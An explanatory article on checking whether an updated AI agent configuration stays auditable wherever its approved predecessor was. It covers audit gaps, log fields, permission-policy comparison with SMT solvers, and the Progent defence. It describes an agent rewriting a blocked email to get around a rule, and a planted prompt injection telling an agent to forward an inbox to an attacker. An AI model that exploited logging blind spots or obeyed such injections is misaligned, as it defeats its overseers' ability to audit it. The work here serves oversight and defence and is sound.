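# Deciding whether one AI agent configuration is auditable wherever another one is

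## Agents, their configurations and the records they leave

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents read files, query databases, send email and issue payments, often without human approval between steps. A company or regulator may review an agent before it is deployed, but its operators usually change it afterwards by adding tools, loosening permissions, altering what is logged or replacing the model with a newer one. Any of these changes can create a blind spot, meaning a course of action that no auditor could later reconstruct or check. If an update creates no blind spots beyond those in the approved version, the new version is auditable wherever the approved one is.

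### The agent loop

An agent's model only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the *harness*, carries out actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as what turns a base model into an agent by controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when a run may stop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tool definitions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the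 model replies without requesting a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request. In a short example from Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests, and the agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

A tool call can be checked after the model requests it and before it runs. A *permission policy* is a set of machine-readable rules that determine which tool calls, with which arguments, may go ahead. The harness can apply these rules. In Anthropic's software, for example, a developer can attach a function, known as a hook, that rejects a call before it runs. The model then receives the rejection as the result of its call and typically tries another approach. The rules can also be applied outside the agent's code, in a gateway that traffic between the agent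 and its tools must pass through. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces such a product, with rules written in a policy language called Cedar. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example policy that allows only a user named John to use a refund tool, with a limit of 500 dollars.

Such checks take little time, but they do not always cover every tool. Bolin explains that Codex confines only its own command-line tool to a sandbox (a restricted area of the machine), and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

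Once a call has passed the check, the tool acts, and some component, usually the harness, may write a log entry. A gateway or the tool's own server may also keep a log. The loop doesn't require a log entry for the action to happen, so an email goes out even if no component logs it. An *action path* is the sequence of actions with outside effects that a run produces, and the *record* is all the evidence that the path leaves for an auditor, whoever wrote it.

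### What a configuration contains

Anthropic's *Define your agent* defines an agent as a versioned configuration that bundles a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions), tools, skills and MCP servers. MCP servers are outside programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. An auditor needs a somewhat wider definition, because permission and logging rules matter as much as the model. In this wider sense, a *configuration* is everything the operator fixes before a run starts.

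| Part | What it settles | A routine change (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which calls the agent proposes in a given situation | The operator moves to the model's successor |
| Tools | Which actions exist, and which arguments they take | A document agent gains a calendar tool |
| Permission policy | Which proposed calls go ahead | Email may now go to any address, where before it could reach one outside law firm |
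| Harness, with its instructions and approval steps | How calls reach the tools, and what happens after a failure or a refusal | A new release retries failed calls automatically |
| Logging rules | Which events and fields the log keeps | To save storage, the log drops the recipient's address |

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a finer inventory of ten groups of fields, modelled on the component lists that software suppliers give their customers. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents and then planted 33 changes in the inventories, including added tools, wider permissions, disabled logging, removed approval steps and a different model provider. A program that compared the old and new inventories found all 33 changes and classified each correctly. The test was limited because every planted change altered a field that the program reads, and Dutta and Moharir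 concede that the method depends on accurate declarations. Still, it shows that an operator who records a configuration in structured form can at least detect that it has changed, though deciding whether the change matters for audit is a separate and harder problem.

Updates that change what an agent can do can be easy to overlook. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes one in Desktop Commander, a tool server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the relevant tool accepted a command and a time limit, and refused any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted a field named "shell", with any text as its value, which let the agent choose the program that would interpret the command. Every old call still worked, so the update was compatible by the usual software standards. But a permission rule written for one interpreter does not determine what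 may run under another.

Such releases are frequent. The same study counted 1,856 stable releases of 45 server packages between January 2025 and September 2026, roughly two a month for each package. In a sample of these releases, at least 76 of 580 backward-compatible changes to tools added or widened an argument that affects what the agent acts on, where data goes or how an action runs. These cases cluster in a few servers, so the count should not be taken as a general rate. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products that connect to or scan such servers and found none that asks the user for fresh approval when a tool's inputs widen, although they could not determine this for two of the eight. Bolin notes that a server can even change its list of tools during a session.

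Replacing the model changes what the agent does under the same written rules. According to *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026), the agent can then fail at cases it used to handle and succeed at others. The changeover may also take a while. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, describe how Anthropic updated a research agent whose runs were so long that an update could arrive mid-run. The team kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic across gradually. Two configurations are then running at once, so a log entry is of limited use to an auditor unless it identifies which one produced it.

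### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably. Its example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company now has to find out what happened, whether that complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

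The goal is *accountability*, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and can assign responsibility for a violation. A system has *auditability* if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. *Auditing* means reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence and checking it against the policy. The distinction matters for updates because auditing happens after the run, sometimes months later, whereas auditability depends on choices the operator made beforehand. For example, an engineer who trims a log format may determine the outcome of a later audit.

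A long log can still omit what an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues give the example of an entry that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned. If the policy forbids certain queries, the auditor cannot reach a *verdict*, a finding that the action complied or did not, and has to report that the question is undecidable. A log can also omit context. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether it was the agent's first attempt or a retry that got around the rule. Roughly, an action path is auditable when an auditor can determine from its record whether it complied.

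Nian and colleagues measure auditability partly by proportions, such as the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record, and call a run auditable when each measure reaches a threshold the operator has chosen. This is sensible for judging a single system but a poor guide to an update, because comparing two versions requires knowing which actions are missing from the record. If the March and April versions of an agent each log 98 per cent of their actions, they get the same score, even if the unlogged actions were calendar entries in March and payments in April.

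### Evidence before, during and after a run

An auditor can ask different questions before, during and after an agent's run. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, separates these three situations. Before a run, only the plan and the configuration exist, and the auditor can ask whether the agent has permissions that its task does not need. During a run, the auditor sees the steps so far but not the outcome, and can try to predict a failure early. After a run, the whole trace is available, and the auditor can ask whether the run failed, at which step, and from what kind of fault.

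Judging a configuration on its own is difficult. Zhao and colleagues tested methods for spotting excessive permissions on 1,187 configurations, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every permission as excessive scored 0.601. A scanner that combined five rules scored 0.654, and a language model acting as judge scored 0.695 on nearly the same set. Part of the difficulty is that a permission one run never used may still be necessary for another.

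*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), by Zhao and colleagues, illustrates the difference between a configuration and a run record with a worked case whose records were constructed for teaching. A firm states that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. The agent's configuration shows that it is allowed to write to any address and that an approval step exists. This establishes what the agent could do in March, but not what it did.

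For one email in the case, three records match. The agent's log cites a permission, the firm's authorization server shows that a user approved that permission for the same recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway shows the delivery. For a second email, which broke the firm's policy, the agent's log records only a confirmation click in the agent's own chat window. The authorization server's log is complete for the period and contains no matching approval. Elsewhere in the case, the agent's log has a valid digital signature but lists three emails, while the gateway delivered four from the same account.

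The second and third findings depend on an *independent record*, written by a component that neither the agent nor its operators can alter. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but Zhao and colleagues observe in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the Act does not specify which records settle a particular claim.

When a reviewer decides on an update, they may have months of run records for the old version, but only the configuration and perhaps some test runs for the new one. They therefore have to work out from the written configuration what actions future runs could take and what records those runs would leave.

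### Containment, counterexamples and solvers

Reasoning of this kind compares sets. One set is *contained* in another when every member of the first is also a member of the second. For example, when an office replaces its keycards, the doors that the new card opens are contained in the doors that the old card opened if the old card opened all of them too. A door that only the new card opens is a *counterexample*. One counterexample is enough to prove that containment fails, and the caretaker can use it to find the problem. Containment has a direction, so it can still hold when the new card opens fewer doors than the old one.

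The caretaker can try all forty doors, but there are too many possible refund amounts, email addresses and shell commands to test each one. An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") can help. It is a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula true, including formulas about numbers, text and similar data. To test whether a new policy stays within an old one, the analyst asks the solver for a call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If such a call exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. If the solver establishes that none exists, containment holds for every possible call. AWS describes Cedar as a language that machines can analyse by automated reasoning, which makes it suitable for this kind of check.

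In AWS's refund example, the plain-English requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule allows only amounts below $500. A solver searching for an amount that satisfies the requirement but fails the rule would return exactly $500. If it searched for an amount that satisfies the rule but fails the requirement, it would find nothing, because every amount below $500 is also at most $500. The rule is slightly stricter than the requirement, and the mismatch harms only customers who are owed exactly $500.

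Solvers and similar checkers return "unknown" or run out of time on questions that are too hard for them, and a careful reviewer treats either result as a failure to show containment. A checker can also be wrong. Ameur and colleagues compare the inputs that a tool accepts before and after an update. In their tests, the off-the-shelf checker they started from reported containment in 37 of 314 cases where it did not hold. They repaired one known fault and now follow each positive answer with a short random search for counterexamples, which catches errors but does not prove containment when it finds none.

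### A review in March, a change in April

Suppose a firm's document agent passed a review in March, and its operator changed the configuration in April. One cautious response is to let the approval lapse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that each assessment include a machine-readable list of the events that void it, ordinarily including new access, the removal of a critical control, and any change of model or harness that can alter tested behaviour. Applying such a list strictly would mean reviewing a frequently updated agent repeatedly, while a looser approach requires somebody to judge which changes count. Someone who drops a log field, for example, may not see that as removing a critical control.

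Comparing permissions alone does not settle the matter either. Suppose an April update restricts the agent to emailing one law firm, where the March version could email anyone, but also stops every log from recording which document was attached. The April permissions are contained in the March permissions, yet an auditor can no longer establish which document the agent sent. Conversely, a new tool can add actions without creating a blind spot if every call to it passes through a gateway that keeps a full and independent record. The comparison therefore has to cover both actions and records. If a reviewer approved the agent in March and its operator changed it in April, what must the operator show before anyone can still rely on the March review?

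## What it means for one configuration to be auditable wherever another is

The operator must show that any course of action an auditor could not check in the April version was already possible and uncheckable in the March version. To test this, a reviewer needs an exact definition of a checkable course of action and a way to compare two sets of them. No published work appears to pose the whole question as a single decision problem, so the definitions and proofs below combine a lemma about agent audits with ideas from program verification and elementary set theory.

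### When a record settles the verdict

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues consider an auditor who applies a fixed rule to the records and answers that a claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is *sound* if it answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. They prove the *same-records lemma*, which states that if two possible histories leave the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must answer "undecidable" in both.

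The rule depends only on the records, so it gives the same answer in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history where it is true, which leaves only "undecidable". A more skilful auditor would do no better, because the records are the same in both histories.

Engineers apply a similar test to machines they can only partly observe. According to *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019), a system is not diagnosable if an arbitrarily long run with a fault and a run without one can produce the same observations.

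Zhao and colleagues state their lemma for claims about a whole period, such as a month of emails. For a single run, the claim is simply that the run's action path complied with the policy. An auditor can then reach a verdict only if every path that could have left the same record has the same verdict. The converse also holds. If all those paths share a verdict, an auditor who knows what the configuration can do, and how it writes its records, can report that verdict without knowing which of the paths the agent took. This leads to three definitions, for a configuration C and a stated policy:

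- **R(C)** is the set of action paths that C can produce. Each action is a call to a particular tool with particular arguments.
- **Aud(C)** is the set of *auditable* paths. A path p in R(C) is auditable if every path in R(C) that leaves the same record as p also has the same verdict as p.
- **Gap(C)**, the *audit gap*, contains the paths in R(C) that are not auditable.

An unauditable path is therefore never the only one. If p is in the gap, some other path leaves the same record but has the opposite verdict, and that path is in the gap too. A poor log thus also harms an operator whose agent behaved well, because the operator cannot prove that it did.

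The definitions assume that each path leaves one record. If a log server sometimes loses entries, a path can leave any one of several records, and it counts as auditable only if each of those records would be enough to determine the verdict.

They also assume that the verdict depends only on the path, which is not true of every policy. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) considers an auditor who must decide whether a physician acted for the purpose of treatment. The auditor collects every behaviour that could have produced the log and checks whether a physician planning for treatment might have behaved in any of those ways. If not, the physician broke the rule. If only one behaviour matches the log and it is consistent with treatment, the same actions could still have served a different purpose, so even a perfect record of actions would not show whether the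 physician obeyed.

Many real policies mix the two kinds of condition. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) examined the 84 clauses of the US health privacy rule that govern the transmission of records. They estimated that a program could settle every basic condition in 17 clauses and at least 80 per cent of them in another 24. The rest depend more heavily on human judgement, for example about whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious. To compare configurations, a reviewer has to start with rules about actions or restate other rules in that form.

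### A rule about outside email

A simplified version of a policy from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates the definitions. A firm's document agent may email an outsider only if a person has already approved a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient. A separate server keeps a complete list of grants, which for the period in question has only one, naming the firm's outside lawyers. The mail tool accepts any address, so the agent can break the rule.

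Suppose the agent can email only two outsiders, the lawyers and a newspaper, and sends at most one email per run. R(C) then has three paths: the agent sends nothing, emails the lawyers, or emails the newspaper. Only emailing the newspaper breaks the rule. The approved configuration logs every email with its recipient, so each path leaves a different record. All three paths are therefore auditable, and the gap is empty.

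Now suppose an update drops the recipient from the log. The agent can do exactly what it could do before, but an email to the lawyers and an email to the newspaper now leave the same entry, so only the run that sends nothing remains auditable. A log like this could meet a published minimum. Zhao and colleagues examined a draft internet standard on identity management for AI agents and found that its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but omit arguments such as the recipient.

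Suppose instead that the log keeps the recipient, but the operator adds a calendar tool. The tool sends invitations to any address, writes nothing to the log, and falls under the same rule about grants. If the agent sends at most one invitation per run, it now has nine possible paths, ignoring the order of the two messages.

| What the log shows | What the agent may have done | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
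| Nothing | Sent nothing, invited the lawyers, or invited the newspaper | Depends on the path |
| An email to the lawyers | Sent only that email, also invited the lawyers, or also invited the newspaper | Depends on the path |
| An email to the newspaper | Sent only that email, also invited the lawyers, or also invited the newspaper | Violation in every case |

Before the update, a log entry for an email to the lawyers was enough to audit the run. The same entry is no longer enough, because the agent may also have sent the newspaper an invitation. Even a run in which the agent did nothing has become unauditable. Both paths are now in the gap, although the operator did not change how either is logged.

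Garg and colleagues help explain this by modelling a log as labelling each basic statement true, false or unknown. When the mail log covered every route, the absence of an entry made "the agent wrote to the newspaper" false. Once an unlogged route exists, the same absence leaves that statement unknown, so the log contains less information even though its text has not changed.

The email to the newspaper is still auditable, because nothing else the agent does can undo the violation. Zhao and colleagues prove a general form of this asymmetry. If the list of grants is complete, one authenticated action without a grant contradicts the claim that every action had one. But if the agent could always have committed a further violation without changing any record outside its operators' control, no sound rule can support the claim.

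An unlogged tool does not always create a gap. If the calendar tool can invite only the lawyers, every invitation complies, and any possible record is again enough to determine the verdict. Similarly, the operator could safely drop the recipient from the log if the same update restricted the mail tool to the lawyers' address, since every logged email must then have gone there. In both cases the auditor infers what the log omits from the permissions, and so relies on the operator to enforce them.

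### Why other possible paths matter

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *trace property* as a requirement that an analyst can check one run at a time, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file." A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the whole set of possible runs. Auditability has to be described as a hyperproperty, because whether a path is auditable depends on what else the agent could have done.

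One of their examples, *observational determinism*, has nearly the same form as the requirement that the gap be empty. It applies to a system that holds secrets, and requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to a user without clearance continue to look the same to that user. An empty gap requires that any two paths with the same record have the same verdict. A requirement of this form still holds when the system loses some of its possible runs, because every remaining pair of runs already satisfied it.

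Other security requirements can fail when behaviour is removed from a system. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. A later version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original could not do, but it leaks the secret. Auditability is easier to handle because, if the surviving paths keep their records, removing paths can only shrink the gap and adding paths can only enlarge it.

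When it is unclear what a configuration can do, a reviewer can safely overstate what the updated version can do, since that can only make its gap look larger, but overstating what the approved version could do is dangerous. Suppose the March permissions allowed payments, but the operator had not installed a payment tool. A reviewer who counts payments as possible in March will include them in the March gap. If April adds a payment tool with poor logging, the reviewer will then mistake a new blind spot for an old one.

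### Three ways to compare an update with its predecessor

Let C be the approved configuration and C′ the updated one. The symbol ⊆ means "lies within", and ∩ picks out the members that two sets share. A reviewer might require any of these relations:

- **No new behaviour**, R(C′) ⊆ R(C): the updated version can take only paths that the approved version could take.
- **Coverage preservation**, Aud(C) ∩ R(C′) ⊆ Aud(C′): every path that was auditable, and that the updated version can still take, is still auditable.
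- **Gap containment**, Gap(C′) ⊆ Gap(C): every path in the updated version's gap was already in the approved version's gap.

The email example shows that these requirements differ. The last update in the table below adds a chat tool, subject to the same rule, that can message either outsider. The tool's log entries record that a message was sent, but not to whom.

| Update to the approved configuration | No new behaviour | Coverage preservation | Gap containment |
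|---|---|---|---|
| The log drops the recipient | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| An unlogged calendar tool can invite anyone | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An unlogged calendar tool can invite only the lawyers | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A chat tool logs messages without recipients | Fails | Holds | Fails |

Adding the chat tool does not make the old paths harder to audit, because each chat message leaves a log entry. If the log contains no such entry, the auditor knows that the agent took one of the old paths and can judge the run as before. A run that sends only a chat message is unauditable, but this does not violate coverage preservation because the approved version could not have taken that path.

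Software engineers compare program versions in a similar way. In *Differential Assertion Checking*, Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013) look for a case where the old version of a program passes its internal checks and the new version fails them. Checking coverage preservation means looking for a path that was auditable under the old configuration but is not under the new one. Lahiri and colleagues argue that proving a version no worse than its predecessor often takes much less work than proving it correct.

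Lahiri and colleagues illustrate this with a bug fix to a routine that copies text from one area of memory to another. To prove the fixed version safe on its own, an analyst has to state how large each area is, how those sizes relate to the routine's inputs, and what stays true as the copying proceeds. The analyst can prove that the fixed version reads and writes only where the old one did without those assumptions about the inputs. When Lahiri and colleagues reversed the comparison, their method returned a counterexample that exposed the original bug. They acknowledge that the relative guarantee is weaker. It is weaker for agents too, because an update can pass the comparison and still be nearly impossible to audit if the approved version logged almost nothing.

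Their method compares versions input by input, which is a problem when a program can behave in several ways on one input. Suppose the old version passes on only some runs of an input, while the new version always fails. Their definition counts this as an error introduced by the new version, but an earlier definition does not, because it covers only inputs where every old run passed. The same problem arises with agents, which may respond differently each time they receive the same request. Comparing configurations path by path avoids it, although the reviewer must first match up any tools that the update has renamed.

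A relative test should also allow improvement. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026), a paper on verifying code changes, contrasts full equivalence, which preserves old bugs, with a condition that requires two versions to agree only where the old one was correct. The new version may differ elsewhere, so it can fix faults. Gap containment similarly lets an operator close old gaps.

### How the relations fit together

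Gap containment holds if and only if coverage preservation holds and every new path (one in R(C′) but not in R(C)) is auditable under C′.

*Proof.* Suppose first that gap containment holds. Then any path that C′ can take but that is not auditable under C′ is in Gap(C′), and therefore in Gap(C). A path that was auditable under C is not in Gap(C), so if C′ can still take it, it is auditable under C′. Coverage preservation therefore holds. A wholly new path is not in Gap(C) either, because Gap(C) contains only paths that C could take, so it is also auditable under C′.

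Conversely, suppose that both conditions hold, and take any path in Gap(C′). It cannot be wholly new, because every wholly new path is auditable. So C could take it. It cannot have been auditable under C either, because coverage preservation would then make it auditable under C′. It was therefore already in Gap(C). ∎

A reviewer can check separately whether the old paths are still auditable and whether the new ones are. If a comparison of permissions and tools shows that there are no new paths, coverage preservation is enough to establish gap containment.

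### Updates that follow one another

An operator who updates an agent every few weeks will want to compare each version with the one before. The operator can combine these comparisons because gap containment is *transitive*. If May's gap lies within April's, and April's lies within March's, then May's lies within March's.

Coverage preservation is not transitive. Suppose the March version logs each email with its recipient. The operator removes the mail tool in April and restores it in May, but the new log records only that an email was sent.

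The step from March to April passes because the only path left is the one in which the agent sends nothing, and that path remains auditable. The step from April to May also passes, because sending nothing still leaves an empty log, while every email leaves an entry. Yet the two updates together do not preserve coverage, because emails to the lawyers and to the newspaper could be told apart in March but not in May.

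This example depends on the incomplete log entry. If the mail tool had come back with no logging, an email to the newspaper could have left the log empty. The run that sends nothing would then no longer have been auditable, and the comparison between April and May would have failed.

Gap containment catches the problem in May in either case, because the email paths are new relative to April and are not auditable. It can also raise a false alarm. If a path was already in the gap in March, disappeared in April and returned in May, the May version fails against April but may pass against March. Before rejecting a version that fails a step-by-step comparison, a reviewer should therefore compare it directly with the approved version. Under coverage preservation, a reviewer should always make that direct comparison, because each version can pass against the one before it while the latest fails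 against the approved one.

### A sufficient condition

Checking gap containment directly means considering pairs of paths, their records and their verdicts, but a simpler condition is sometimes enough. Coverage preservation and gap containment both hold if C′ adds no new behaviour and, for every path C′ can take, the old record can be computed from the new one. The second requirement is met, for example, if the new log renames some fields and adds others but keeps all the old information.

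*Proof.* Write rec(p) for the record that path p leaves under C, and rec′(p) for the record it leaves under C′. By assumption, there is a function f such that f(rec′(p)) = rec(p) for every p in R(C′). Take a path p that was auditable under C and that C′ can still take. Let q be any path in R(C′) that leaves the same new record, so that rec′(q) = rec′(p). Applying f to both sides gives rec(q) = rec(p). Since C′ adds no behaviour, q is also in R(C). And since p was auditable under C, q must have the same verdict as p. This is true of every such q, so p is auditable under C′ and coverage preservation holds. There are no wholly new paths, so gap containment follows from the equivalence proved earlier. ∎

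The unlogged calendar tool shows why the proof needs the assumption about behaviour. For every old path, the new log is identical to the old one, so computing the old record is trivial. But q can now be a path that did not exist before, such as an email to the lawyers followed by an invitation to the newspaper.

Earlier work on logs supports the condition. Garg and colleagues prove that if a log gains information, with some unknown statements becoming true or false and settled ones staying the same, every verdict it already supported still stands. *Correct Audit Logging* (Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka, 2016) defines an ordering in which one log ranks at least as high as another if it contains at least as much information. The paper uses this ordering to compare a log with a specification of what the log should contain. Here the comparison is between the records that two configurations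 leave.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the approved log also records the size of each email, and the update drops that field. No program can recover the old record from the new one, but the policy depends only on the recipient, so every path remains auditable.

The stronger condition protects every policy at once, including policies nobody has written yet. If an update adds no behaviour, the old record is computable from the new one exactly when coverage preservation holds for every possible policy. The proof above works for any policy, which gives one direction. For the other, suppose the old record is not computable from the new one. Then some paths p and q leave the same new record but had different old ones. Consider a policy that forbids exactly those paths whose old record matches that of q. Under C, every record determines the verdict, but under C′, p and q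 share a record and have opposite verdicts, so coverage preservation fails for this policy.

*Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar relationship between programs. One program is "more-correct" than another for a given specification if it works on every input where the other works. Refinement is a stronger relation. One program *refines* another exactly when it is more-correct for every specification.

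A hospital example from Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues shows why protection against unknown policies can matter. Some medical record systems let staff override access controls in an emergency, which is known as "breaking the glass". If a patient's information later leaks, the hospital needs to know who read that patient's files. Nobody knows in advance which patient this will be, so the log has to cover every sensitive read that follows an override. An operator who drops a field because no current rule uses it risks losing information that a later investigation will need.

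### Comparing rates

Nian and colleagues' threshold definition of auditability uses seven measures, including the share of actions recorded, the average share of required fields that survive for each recorded action, and the share of policies that an auditor can decide. Nian and colleagues acknowledge offering no empirical guidance on where to set the thresholds.

Scores can stay the same when the missing fields change, just as they can when the missing actions change. Suppose a firm has twenty rules about its agent's emails, and each rule depends on a different one of twenty fields. The March log omits the fingerprint that identifies the attachment. The April log restores the fingerprint but omits the recipient. If the agent only sends emails and every email appears in the log, both versions score 100 per cent for recorded actions, 95 per cent for surviving fields and 95 per cent for decidable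 policies. If nothing else has changed, no choice of thresholds can separate the two versions, even though an auditor could check the recipient rule in March but not in April.

Comparing the sets separately for each rule shows that the gap for the attachment rule has closed and the gap for the recipient rule has opened. The reviewer can show the operator an email to the newspaper as a counterexample. The framework of Nian and colleagues contains what is needed to detect the problem within one version. They prove that a policy is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant entry, however many other events the log contains. They lose the identity of the missing field only when they turn the results into a percentage.

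Benabdelali and colleagues point out that a program that is more correct than another is at least as reliable, whatever the probability of each input. Similarly, an audit gap that lies within another is no more likely to occur than the other, for any fixed probabilities of the agent's possible paths.

However, an update to an agent can change those probabilities, because an agent's configuration influences which paths it takes, whereas a program's inputs usually come from outside it. Suppose the March and April versions of an agent have the same unlogged mail route, but the March version uses it for 5 per cent of its emails and the April version for 40 per cent. Gap containment holds because the set of unauditable paths is the same, but an auditor will be unable to reach a verdict on many more runs. An operator who needs to know how often this happens still has to measure the rate on runs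 of the new version.

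## Comparing what two permission policies allow

Of the relations a reviewer might require, "no new behaviour" has the best tools, because a permission policy is a written text with an exact meaning. The comparison is simplest when each policy permits or denies a call based only on its tool and arguments, not on what the agent did earlier in the run. The permitted paths are then those made up entirely of permitted calls. A path is new exactly when at least one of its calls is new, so a reviewer can compare two sets of calls instead of two sets of paths. A rule that lets the agent send at most ten emails depends on earlier calls, so it requires a comparison of whole sequences.

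### How Progent compares two policies

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules before the call runs. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value or a text pattern. The system permits a call if at least one allow rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and blocks all others.

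Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of calls that a policy P allows. Replacing P with P′ is a *narrowing* if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), which includes the case where the two sets are equal. Any other replacement is an *expansion*. Progent decides which it is as follows:

1. For each tool, it writes a formula that is true of exactly those arguments v with which P allows a call: some allow rule for the tool matches v, and no forbid rule does. It writes a second formula for P′ in the same way.
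2. It combines them into the condition "P′ allows v and P does not".
3. It passes this condition to an SMT solver called Z3. If the condition has no solution for any tool, the update is a narrowing. Any solution is a call that the update newly allows.

An update can allow some new calls and withdraw others, so that neither the old nor the new set of allowed calls contains the other. The paper's overview describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of calls, which would exclude such updates. Its formal definition and algorithm count them as expansions. This is the safe choice because withdrawing one permission does not make up for granting another.

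Progent uses the comparison within a single task. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. This is an expansion and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting Slack messages to that name, and Progent applies this narrowing automatically. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If that instruction leads the model to propose a rule allowing outgoing email, the solver identifies another expansion, which whoever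 approves expansions can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. These updates came from a model adjusting its own rules during a task, so the figure is not an estimate of how often an operator's April release would fail the same test.

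The solver can show that an update allows something new, but someone still has to decide whether the new permission is acceptable. When every such update was approved automatically, planted attacks succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.9 per cent with no defence. Human review reduced the rate to zero, but the experiment assumed that the reviewer would never give the agent unrestricted use of a payment tool.

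### An email rule that looks stricter

The same method works between two releases of an agent. Take an invented mail tool with two arguments: the recipient's address, *to*, and the size of the attachment in megabytes, *size*. The March policy allows a call if *to* ends with "@hartlaw.example" and *size* is at most 10. In April the operator halves the size limit and, while retyping the rule, leaves out the "@". The new policy appears stricter. To test it, the reviewer gives the solver this condition:

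(*to* ends with "hartlaw.example" ∧ *size* ≤ 5) ∧ ¬(*to* ends with "@hartlaw.example" ∧ *size* ≤ 10)

Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Any size up to 5 is also at most 10, so the condition can hold only if the address ends in "hartlaw.example" but not in "@hartlaw.example". One solution is *to* = "editor@nothartlaw.example" with *size* = 1. The agent is now allowed to send documents to a stranger whose domain name ends in the same letters.

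Swapping the two policies gives a condition for calls that only the March policy allowed. One solution is an 8-megabyte attachment to "jo@hartlaw.example". The policies are therefore incomparable, and Progent would classify the update as an expansion. If the operator restores the "@", the original condition requires a size that is at most 5 megabytes and more than 10. No size meets both requirements, which proves that the update narrows the policy for every address and size.

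The solver might instead have returned *to* = "hartlaw.example". That text satisfies the condition, but it is not an email address, and the mail tool would reject it. To avoid such false counterexamples, the analyst has to add a condition that describes valid addresses.

### From Margrave to Cedar Analysis

Software for comparing policies predates language-model agents. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented Margrave, a tool for policies written in the standard language XACML, in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005). Given two versions of a policy, Margrave can list the requests that the old version denied and the new one permits. It represents each policy as a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the request, and it supports only part of XACML.

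In the paper's example, an administrator adds teaching assistants to a university's rules about grades and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave found eight changes that granted new access, four of which involved external grades, for which only faculty should be responsible. The administrator could spot the mistake from the list of changes without having written a rule about external grades beforehand, because the update should not have affected external grades at all. This is a practical advantage of comparing versions, since few organisations have a complete written statement of what their policies must prevent.

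Amazon's Zelkova applied SMT solvers to the policies that control access to Amazon's cloud services. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes its basic operation as deciding whether one policy is less permissive than another, or equally permissive. In the paper's example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows every request that X allows. The reverse is false because Y also lets strangers read the answers, which someone focused on the rule about students could easily miss.

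Comparing two policies that contain wildcards is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In practice, Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova took under 160 milliseconds on 99 per cent of questions about real policies. Similar checks are now routine. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) uses one to test whether a policy grants any request that it should refuse, and claims no new algorithm because existing tools already solve the problem.

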